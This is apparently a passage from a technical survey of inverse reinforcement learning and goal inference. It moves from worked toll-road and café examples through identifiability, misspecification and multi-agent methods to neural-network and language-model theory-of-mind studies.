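Subtracting this equation from the first gives 2p = 1.39, so p is about 0.69 and m about 0.28. A minute is worth 0.28/0.69 of a pound, or about £0.40, which is £24 an hour. The observer can now predict choices nobody has made yet. A road that saves 15 minutes for £5 would be worth 0.69 units more than the free one, so about 67% of drivers should take it.

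Both of these weights are multiplied by the softmax setting β, which controls how reliably drivers choose the better option. Drivers who cared half as much about both time and money, but had twice the β, would behave in exactly the same way. The 40p figure doesn't depend on β, because β cancels out of the ratio of the two weights.

The second observation has to involve a different trade-off. If the other toll road had saved 20 minutes for £4, every pair of weights that fits the first fact would predict that 94% of drivers would take it, so the observer would have learned nothing more about the weights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied the general problem for agents that choose in this noisy way, and showed that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching an agent with the same reward function act in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors.

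The fitting procedure reaches the same answer as the algebra. Suppose the current guess is 0.14 per minute and zero per pound. This fits the £2 road but predicts that 80% of drivers will also take the £4 road, so that the average driver saves 8 minutes and spends £3.20. The observed averages are 5 minutes and £2. The first gradient step therefore lowers the weight on minutes and raises the weight on pounds, and further small steps lead to 0.28 and 0.69.

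### Bayesian IRL

The toll example uses exact percentages, which an observer could only get from an unlimited number of drivers. With a handful of drivers, several sets of weights remain plausible, and reporting only the best one hides this uncertainty. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir instead compute a posterior over reward functions. They apply Bayes' rule with reward functions in place of goals, and take the likelihood of each observed action from the softmax rule. The table shows the calculation for three sets of weights that fit the £2 toll equally well and start with equal probabilities.

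| Value of a minute | Value of a pound | Predicted share paying £4 | Posterior if 1 of 2 drivers pays | Posterior if 5 of 10 pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| 0.28 | 0.69 | 50% | 53% | 90% |
| 0.54 | 2 | 7% | 13% | 0.1% |

Half the drivers pay in both cases, so a method that returns only the best answer would pick the middle row both times. The posterior also shows that two drivers are weak evidence and ten are much stronger.

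The prior lets the observer use what it already knows about the kind of task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero for tasks where most situations probably don't matter to the agent, and one with peaks at low and high rewards for tasks where a few situations are probably goals. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. When the agent is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours small rewards.

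A real problem has too many possible reward functions to list in a table. The program therefore moves among them by proposing a small random change to the rewards at each step. It always accepts a change to a more probable reward function, and sometimes accepts a change to a less probable one. In the long run it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so a record of its visits approximates the posterior. To save time, it revises the agent's best policy only when a change in the rewards makes some other action better.

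Ramachandran and Amir tested this in random environments with 10 to 1,000 situations. Some of the simulated agents had stopped learning before they reached the best policy, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, which assumes a perfect agent.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a program acting on the agent's behalf minimises its expected loss by following the best policy for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. But the average can describe the agent poorly. If an observer thinks that an agent loves either room A or room B, with equal probability, then the average reward function represents an agent that likes both moderately, which the observer does not believe.

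### Several agents at once

So far, other drivers have been part of the environment. In real traffic, each driver's best lane depends on what the others do, so an observer who wants to infer everyone's rewards has to assume something about how the drivers respond to each other.

Methods for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents often assume that the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent instead follows the softmax rule given what the others do, so it favours better actions but does not always choose the best one. Teammates who have just met may be in neither equilibrium, because they are still working out what the others want.

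In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) assume that the agents' behaviour is a Nash equilibrium and split the problem into one single-agent IRL problem per agent. For each agent, they fix the other agents' behaviour as observed and look for rewards that make the agent's own behaviour optimal. These rewards reproduce the agents' behaviour but can be very different from the rewards that actually motivated it.

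Fu and colleagues' clearest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach the same crossing. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. The observer sees one driver swerve and the other go straight. The method gives the driver who went straight a reward of 0.27 for going straight and −0.23 for swerving, whatever the other driver does. These rewards fit the observed game perfectly, but an agent that followed them would go straight even when the other driver did too, because the observer never saw what this driver does in that case. Fu and colleagues suggest watching the same agent with different partners. In their own experiments they used settings such as auctions, where behaviour at equilibrium can determine the rewards.

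An opponent may also choose its actions to mislead the observer. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker on a computer network and a defender who has to protect the network while inferring the attacker's goal. The attacker knows its own goal and takes the defender's inference into account when it chooses its actions. The method computes strategies for both sides together. In simulations, the resulting defence did better than one based on earlier multi-agent IRL, which learns rewards first and then treats them as fixed.

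### Teammates who infer each other's goals

In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) infer the reward functions of teammates who don't know each other's goals in advance. The observer first estimates what each agent could have believed about its partner at each moment. It starts with a short list of possible reward functions for the partner, called profiles, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action. It then runs maximum entropy IRL on one agent at a time, simulating the partner according to those estimated beliefs, so an agent's early actions can reflect a mistaken belief about its partner.

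They tested the method on a simulated search and rescue team with a medic and an explorer. Both could search a grid for victims, but only the medic could treat them or call for help, and the two had to be in the same place to evacuate anybody. Wu and colleagues set the true rewards themselves and recorded 16 runs of 25 steps. This let them compare the recovered weights with the true ones, which is impossible with people. In the last column of this table for the medic, the true rewards were not among the profiles:

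| Medic's reward for | True weight | Recovered, partner's rewards known | Recovered, partner's rewards inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Being near a victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Calling for help | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Inferring the partner's rewards thus worked almost as well as knowing them. But the weights in both recovered columns are far from the true ones. Both columns give waiting about the same weight as evacuating, although the true weight of waiting is a twentieth as large. The medic often had to wait for the explorer before an evacuation, so the two occurred together in the data. Agents that followed the recovered weights still behaved much like the originals, averaging 2.7 evacuations per run compared with 2.9.

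The list of profiles mattered much more. When the observer assumed that each agent believed its partner had exactly the opposite of its real goals, the weights never settled. In the final test, the teammates actually inferred each other's goals as they worked, and the method again recovered rewards that led to similar behaviour. All the agents were simulated, and Wu and colleagues left data from people for later work.

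### Separating altruism from an agent's own rewards

A medic may help an explorer because the medic likes the task or because the medic cares how the explorer gets on. From a single pairing, the two motives can look the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate them by writing each agent's reward as

reward = own reward + λ × average of the other agents' own rewards

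The number λ measures the agent's altruism. At 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and at 1 it cares as much about the others' average welfare as about its own. An agent with a negative λ is willing to give up some of its own welfare to harm others. If everyone's λ is −1, the others together always lose whatever one agent gains.

Watching an agent in several groups helps an observer distinguish what the agent enjoys from what it does for others' benefit. Suppose a cook keeps passing onions to a partner. Having an onion is worth 4 units to the partner, and the cook acts as though passing one were worth 2. The cook may enjoy passing onions, with an own reward of 2 and a λ of 0, or may get nothing from it but weight the partner's reward by a λ of 0.5. The observer can find out which by watching the cook work with somebody who has no use for onions, because the cook will then keep passing them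 only if he enjoys it.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this. Suppose the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, and the observer sees each agent in two groups where the others behave differently enough. The observer can then determine each agent's λ exactly and that agent's own rewards up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. In practice, it is hard to check whether the groups differ enough, and data are limited, so Villin and Dimitrakakis used Bayesian estimates.

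Their main method first infers which policies each group may have been following. It then gives more weight to rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a softmax response to the others' policies. This avoids computing an equilibrium for every candidate reward and allows for agents that aren't quite in equilibrium.

They tested it on random three-player games with 512 situations and drew each agent's λ from the range −5 to 5. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error for altruism was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.35 with the same amount of data from one group. Two earlier methods, which could use only one group, had errors of 0.86 and 3.3. However, a simpler Bayesian method that does assume an exact equilibrium had an error of 0.059 with a single group. Several groups are therefore not always necessary in practice, although this simpler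 method performed less well with four players.

The second test used a small kitchen based on Overcooked. Three simulated chefs worked two at a time, and each wanted to cook, to deliver meals or both. All of them were selfish or slightly spiteful, with a λ between −0.25 and 0. The program used 1,000 recorded runs to infer what each chef wanted. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner, set its λ to values from −8 to 8, and had it act on the inferred rewards.

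With data from all three pairings, the AI partner behaved almost exactly like one that knew the chefs' true rewards, even at levels of altruism far above any in the recordings. With one of the earlier methods, raising the AI's level of altruism (λ) did not help the other chef, and sometimes left that chef worse off, because the AI was working from a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

These chefs' goals were easier to infer than people's would be, because the chefs treated every colleague with the same degree of altruism and knew each other's tastes from the start. Villin and Dimitrakakis needed the second assumption because the chefs would otherwise change their behaviour as they learned about each other, as the teammates in the rescue task did. They suggest future work on learning from agents whose behaviour changes in this way.

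## Why do many different goals fit the same behaviour?

An observer that has only seen drivers face a £2 toll cannot tell those who ignore money from those who care about it a great deal, however many drivers it watches. A reward function is identifiable if the data could, in principle, single it out, so the drivers' reward functions are not identifiable from these data. Researchers call the set of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour the feasible reward set. This set is large partly because some changes to a reward function never affect behaviour, and partly because the observer has to guess how the agent, or each of several agents, turns rewards into actions.

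### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Doubling every reward doubles the total for every route, so the best route stays the best. Under the softmax rule, halving β cancels out the change, as in the toll example. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, adds that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the length of the trip is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose a walker gets −1 for every step until he reaches a café. Adding 2 to each of those rewards makes every step worth +1, so he would get the highest total by never arriving.

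Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the discounted potential of the situation it enters and pays the potential of the one it leaves. Over a long path these amounts cancel, apart from the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every path. The best policy therefore stays the same.

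For example, a man walks from his home to a café across a bridge and gets a reward of 10 for arriving. γ is 0.9, the bridge has a potential of 20, and everywhere else has a potential of zero.

| Move | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | 0 | 18 |
| Bridge to café | 10 | −10 |
| Bridge to home | 0 | −20 |
| Standing still on the bridge | 0 | −2 |

Going to the café is worth 9 in both columns, since 0 + 0.9 × 10 equals 18 − 0.9 × 10. Walking to the bridge and standing there forever is worth 0 in both. The walker behaves the same way in both cases, but the right-hand column describes someone who loves stepping onto the bridge and hates arriving at the café.

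In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that two reward functions produce the same softmax behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the average unchanged. Suppose a road is clear on half the days and jammed on the rest, and taking it is worth 5 to a driver on average. A trip may be worth 5 whatever the traffic, 10 when the road is clear and nothing when it is jammed, or the reverse. If the driver has to choose before seeing the traffic, the choice is the same in all three cases. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimation method can tell such rewards apart using behaviour alone, because they predict identical data.

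A perfect planner reveals even less about his goals. If he always chooses the café over the library and the pub, he never shows which of the other two he prefers. Under the softmax rule, he would occasionally choose each of them, and choose the one he liked better more often.

### Predicting a new situation

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the observer knows the choice rule and only wants to predict a softmax agent in the same environment. All the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order there, so the observer can use any of them. But they can disagree if the environment changes. For example, if roadworks jam the road every day, taking it is worth 5, 0 or 10 to the driver, depending on which reward function is true.

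The walker's reshaped reward also fails if he becomes less patient. With γ at 0.5, he would still go to the café under his original reward. Under the reshaped reward, the café is worth 13 but standing on the bridge forever is worth 16, so an observer would wrongly predict that he stops there. If the bridge's potential is 120 instead of 20, reducing γ from 0.9 to just 0.89 causes the same error. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard choice rules can guarantee that an inferred reward function will work under a different discount factor or different effects of actions, however small the difference. This is a worst-case result, and many reward functions in the feasible set would still give good predictions.

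One remedy is to watch the agent in several environments, as Cao and colleagues showed. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) considered an observer who can choose how actions change the situation. They proved that this observer can recover the reward function except for its scale and an added constant, which is as much as theory allows. Neither unknown affects which behaviour is best. They also proved that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically.

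Most observers have to use whatever environments they can find, and these may not be enough to identify an agent's goals. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in some cases where part of the situation is outside the agents' control, observing more agents can never reveal the full reward function. For example, if nothing a walker does affects the weather or where he experiences it, his choices cannot show how much he enjoys sunshine for its own sake. That enjoyment would affect his choices only if he could choose between a sunny town and a rainy one.

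Predicting an agent's behaviour doesn't always require fully identifying its reward function. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that an inferred reward function is guaranteed to transfer to new environments if the observed environments are different enough, even when the reward function remains ambiguous.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which environments an observer should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method estimates how much a demonstration in each environment would teach the observer about the reward function, and the observer gets its next demonstration in the most informative one. They tested it on random simulated environments with 20 situations and five actions. The observer saw 100 demonstrations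 from a set of ten environments, then had to act on the inferred rewards in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss of reward in any new environment, multiplied by 100.

| Where the observer watched | Ten environments, all about equally different | Ten environments, some much more alike than others |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| All ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
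| The most informative one each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Using varied environments thus helped greatly in the first set, where choosing them carefully added little. In the second set, taking turns among environments wasted demonstrations on nearly identical ones.

In another test, with 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in the mazes judged most informative worked as well as 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn. The chosen mazes often had walls blocking every goal. An agent trapped in an open area with no goals wanders at random, which shows that it values all the reachable squares equally.

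Villin and colleagues also proved that the possible error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the observer sees more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments, so more demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce it. Their main results assume that the agent follows the softmax rule and that the observer knows β.

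### Separating goals from mistakes

Varied environments may not help if the observer doesn't know how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a planner, a rule p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and confusion. The observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

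Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any policy fits any reward function under some planner. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy is enough to prove this. A walker who goes to the café every day could therefore want anything, if he would go there regardless of what he wants.

A perfect maximiser of R also acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. A walker who loves the café and always does what is best by his own standards takes the same shortest route there as a walker who hates it and always does what is worst by his. In the toll example, if β and the values drivers place on time and money all become negative, the signs cancel and the model still predicts that 80% of drivers pay the £2 toll. These drivers would want to lose time and money, but would usually pick the option they liked less.

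More observation cannot settle which goal an agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations it has never faced, and different goals still fit. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises a reward function R behaves the same in every environment as one that perfectly minimises −R. An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the observed agent's behaviour would make the assistant's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

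Most people would dismiss the café-hater as far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't help to rule out such explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation.

They start with the simplest planner and reward function that together produce the policy. A program that contains both can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes one short instruction. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of these useless explanations:

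| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, otherwise 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, otherwise 0 |

All three explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one. Reversing the signs in the true explanation takes very little code, so the reversed version is about as simple as the true one.

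This step depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single symbol 0 and all the others take many pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions just described lengthen a program by at most a small amount, c. They leave the size of c to intuition. But each instruction only applies a rule, finds the largest number in a list or changes a sign, which takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language.

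They also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the useless ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person's answers may change with the order of the questions.

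These points show that the true explanation is complicated, but not that a simpler one would fit the behaviour equally well. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if goals and biases produce it, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. Even so, preferring simpler explanations would hardly help distinguish a person's real goals from their exact opposites.

The observer therefore has to assume something about rationality that it cannot learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Requiring β to be positive in the softmax rule is one such assumption, and it excludes drivers who usually choose what they like less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses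 another. Its method picks the reward function in the feasible set under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy that the observer knows or assumes to be much worse. The method can also penalise reward functions under which actions that no demonstrator took would be optimal.

### Assuming the wrong choice rule

An assumption about rationality can narrow the feasible set and still be wrong. Misspecification is a mismatch between how the observer assumes an agent chooses and how it does choose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches an observer with unlimited data can tolerate. They ask whether the inferred reward function is sure to identify the best policies, and whether it is sure to rank all policies correctly. For an observer who assumes the softmax rule, the answers are:

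| What the observer gets wrong | Best policies correct? | Whole ranking correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The form of the rule, though the best actions are still the likeliest | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The form of the rule, and a worse action is likeliest | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| How actions change the situation | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

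A wrong β only rescales the rewards. The second row covers any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and its best actions most often. Suppose a walker goes to the café on 60% of days, to the library on 30% and to the pub on 10%. The observer infers that he likes the café most, then the library, then the pub. If he actually prefers the pub to the library, but goes to the library out of habit when he isn't paying attention, the observer is right about his favourite but has the other two in the wrong order.

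Someone who misreads the map in the same way at every junction takes a wrong turn more often than the right one, so he belongs in the third row. The observer may conclude that he wants to go where the wrong turns lead.

If an observer assumes the agent is a perfect planner, any error about the agent's choice rule can lead to the wrong goal. An observer who uses maximal causal entropy, a later version of the maximum entropy model, can still rank all policies correctly if only the noise level is wrong, but any other error about the choice rule can make the ranking wrong.

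An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge what someone wants. Suppose a meal at a café three streets away is worth 8 to a walker and a snack next door is worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.8 per street, the café is worth only 8 × 0.8³, or about 4.1, from where he stands, so he buys the snack. An observer who assumes that he doesn't mind waiting concludes that he likes the snack at least as much as the meal, and would make the wrong prediction if the café moved next door.

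Small errors in the discount factor, or in the observer's model of what actions do, can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measured the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. They proved that even a tiny error in either assumption can produce a difference of about 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large. This happens because, as with the walker on the bridge, large rewards and penalties that cancel out exactly under one discount factor no longer do so under another.

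The same paper shows that a small error in estimating an agent's policy can also lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. If a driver takes the toll road 50.1% of the time but the observer estimates 49.9%, the observer infers the opposite preference. But the proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between their options, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such agents may be unlikely.

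Knowing more about the agent's goal can remove some of these problems. If the observer knows that only one event is rewarding, such as arriving at a particular place, assuming the wrong discount factor may do no harm, because it doesn't change which policies are best. Better models of the agent also help. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about how people choose led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate assumptions reduced those errors.

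Leaving something out of the model can have the same effect as using the wrong choice rule. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that an inferred reward function can reflect constraints and beliefs that the model omits. For example, if a driver avoids a toll road because the car has no payment tag, an observer who doesn't know about tags will infer a strong dislike of tolls. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other kinds of evidence.

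### When several agents respond to each other

Each agent's best action can also depend on what the others do, which adds more ambiguity. Fu and colleagues used the game of Chicken to show how an inferred reward function can fit one encounter and fail in the next. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses the stag hunt game to extend this point from single reward functions to the whole set of feasible ones.

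In Freihaut and Ramponi's numerical example, two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. Each gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both outcomes in which the hunters make the same choice are Nash equilibria. An observer sees both hunters choose Stag.

If the observer assumes a Nash equilibrium, seeing both hunters choose Stag shows only that neither would gain by switching to Hare while the other chose Stag. The observer learns nothing about a hunter's rewards when the other chooses Hare. The table gives one hunter's rewards in the original game and in two other games that fit the observation equally well. The rewards are the same for both hunters.

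| Hunter's choice | Partner's choice | Original game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hare | Stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare | Hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

In the first alternative, Stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the hunters don't need to coordinate. The second has extra equilibria in which one hunter chooses Stag and the other Hare. In all three games, hunters who both choose Stag should keep doing so. But if one hunter switched to Hare for good, the other should switch too in the original game and stick with Stag in both alternatives.

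The observer could require the rewards to fit every equilibrium of the original game, including the one where both choose Hare. But an observer who sees only one equilibrium doesn't know the others, and in large games even one equilibrium can be too hard to compute.

Freihaut and Ramponi instead assume that the players choose noisily, which gives a quantal response equilibrium. They argue that there is then only one equilibrium, so the observer doesn't have to work out which one the players have settled on. This is true of the hunters in their example, but it requires enough noise. If there were less noise, with β at 5 for both hunters, they could settle into choosing Stag almost every time or Hare almost every time.

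Noise also provides evidence about choices that a perfect player would never make. Suppose the observer knows that β is 0.5 for the first hunter and 1 for the second, and that they choose Stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing Stag over Hare when the partner chooses Stag, and y the gain from choosing Hare over Stag when the partner chooses Hare. The softmax rule gives one equation for each hunter:

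0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 = 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11) / 1 = 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, as in the original game. This excludes both alternatives, since y is −1 in the first and x is 0 in the second. The observer needs to know that both hunters have the same rewards. The observer gets two different equations only because the hunters' noise levels differ.

The observer still knows only the differences between rewards. Suppose each hunter gets 10 when both choose Hare and 9 for choosing Stag when the partner chooses Hare. The difference is still 1, so the hunters would behave exactly as before, but both would now be much better off if they both chose Hare. This doesn't matter for predicting their choices in this game, but an assistant trying to help them could steer them towards the wrong outcome.

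The gap remains because each hunter controls only one of the two choices that determine the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the gap can close when one player's gain is always the other's loss and each player's action adds a separate amount to the reward. An observer who knows the noise levels can then identify the reward function up to a constant.

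## Can neural networks and language models infer goals?

Most of the methods so far need someone to specify how an agent turns goals into actions, and if that specification is wrong, the observer can infer the wrong goal. A neural network can instead learn how agents choose actions by training on examples of their behaviour. The network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them gradually until the program's predictions fit the examples.

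### Learning from many agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built an observer of this kind, called ToMnet. One part of it, the character net, condenses records of what an agent did in earlier episodes into a short list of numbers. The mental state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The prediction net combines both lists with the current situation to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

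ToMnet trains on many different agents. Its weights reflect what those agents have in common, which serves as a prior, and the numbers it computes for a single agent work like a posterior. In the simplest test, each agent on a grid had its own fixed probabilities of moving in each of four directions or staying put. Nearly every agent in one population had a single favourite action, while agents in another population mixed their actions. After seeing an agent move left once, an ideal Bayesian observer would assign a 96% probability to another left move in the first population and 25% in the second. ToMnet learned to approximate the ideal predictions for whichever population it had trained on, and did worse on agents from other populations.

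The next agents had goals. Each planned perfect routes through a small maze containing four objects, and usually strongly preferred one of them. From an agent's behaviour in one maze, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would go for in another. Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for each step, so these agents generally took the nearest object. ToMnet predicted that an agent would seek the same object again if it had gone out of its way to reach it, but would probably just take a nearby object if it had taken the nearest one before.

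ToMnet's best-known result is that it predicted how agents with false beliefs would act. The agents were also neural networks, and each could see only the five-by-five area around it. An agent saw its favourite object but had to visit a marker elsewhere before collecting it. When it reached the marker, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that could see the swap was much less likely to turn back towards the object's old location, while one that could not see it turned back as usual because it still believed the object was there. ToMnet's input included the whole maze and every swap, yet it predicted both reactions, even when its training had included no swaps. Its one systematic error was to predict that distant swaps, which the agents could not see, would slightly affect their behaviour.

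Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this result to training on competent agents with limited sight, not to anything special in the network's design. They tested ToMnet only in grid worlds, where it could observe everything. To get it to state an agent's beliefs, they had to train it on the agents' own belief reports, which a real-world observer would rarely have. ToMnet can also make predictions without inferring a reward function, so accurate predictions don't show that it has identified what an agent wants.

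### Language models and the false-belief test

Language models learn from text, which contains many explanations of why people do things. Researchers usually test them with a task from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. The model has to predict where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it.

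According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski started the debate in 2023 by reporting that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of this kind without specific training. On this view, theory of mind emerged as a by-product of learning language. Critics replied that stories like Sally's are common in training data, so a model could remember the answer or learn a template in which whoever leaves the room looks in the old place. That template would give the wrong answer if Sally watched the move through a window.

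Small changes to the stories did cause failures. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes a program by Sclar and colleagues that searched for stories models would get wrong. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly and Llama-3.1-70B none. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on stories that the same program generated without searching for hard cases. Adults also fail some altered versions of the stories, so these failures alone don't show that models and people solve the task differently.

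Sahin and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct tracks Sally's belief by examining its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They gave the model pairs of stories and copied the output of one head from the first story into the second to see whether the answer changed. One group of heads, in the middle layers, signalled whether Sally's belief was out of date. A later group used that signal to retrieve either the old location or the new one.

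They then replaced Sally's belief with a photograph taken before the object moved, and with a variable in computer code that either kept its old value or changed along with another variable. The model used largely the same middle heads in all three cases. On questions about beliefs, adding the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers at least as much as adding the signal from the belief stories.

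This counts against the idea that the model merely remembers Sally stories, since the code contains no story. It also suggests that the model uses a general method for tracking outdated information. People seem to differ, because one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. A general mechanism may be good enough for an observer if it correctly identifies what the other agent believes. But the Sally story is set up so that she wants the marble, so passing the test doesn't show that a model can work out what someone wants.

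### From a belief to a prediction

Knowing what someone believes is useful mainly because it helps predict what they will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of spoiled milk. A model may correctly label the shopper as unaware of this and still wrongly predict that the shopper will put the carton back.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) compared how well language models identify a person's mental state with how well they predict that person's behaviour. They used SimpleToM, a set of short scenarios with two possible answers to each question. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was making a consistent mistake. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its behaviour score to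 63.2%, so much of the problem was that it didn't use what it had already worked out. Saxena and colleagues tested only fairly small models. They recommend reporting the two abilities separately, because Llama's overall score of 51.5% hides the difference.

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% on the SimpleToM questions and 70.9% overall, slightly below the 71.6% scored by a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The models had to return only an answer label, which may have lowered the scores of those that do better when they reason in writing. Even so, it would be hard to tell from these scores how much models have improved in three years. At a 2026 workshop whose papers appear in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests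 and benchmarks.

### Combining a language model with Bayes' rule

A language model can suggest plausible motives for almost any situation, but it often weighs the evidence for them badly. Bayesian inverse planning weighs evidence correctly, but someone has to supply the hypotheses and likelihoods. Gelpí and colleagues combined the two in a method called LAIP. A language model lists possible preferences and estimates how likely each available action would be under each of them. When the agent acts, an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule to those estimates.

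In the main test of LAIP, an agent can see an open Chinese restaurant from where it starts. It walks on until it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back and eats at the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that the agent likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. With GPT-4o supplying the estimates, LAIP gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o on its own gave it 1.2%, less than the 5% it would get if all 20 hypotheses were equally likely. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised this to 11.9%. Two other prompting methods increased the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, because that was what it finally ate.

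When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still turned back, LAIP assigned the same explanation a probability of only 0.3%. Its inferences therefore depended on what the agent had seen as well as where it went.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested seven language models on ten different paths. With LAIP, all seven models' answers correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, and the correlation for GPT-4o was 0.94. The models' answers without LAIP showed no significant correlation. Several of the smaller models did much worse when they had to compute the posterior themselves instead of having the program do the arithmetic.

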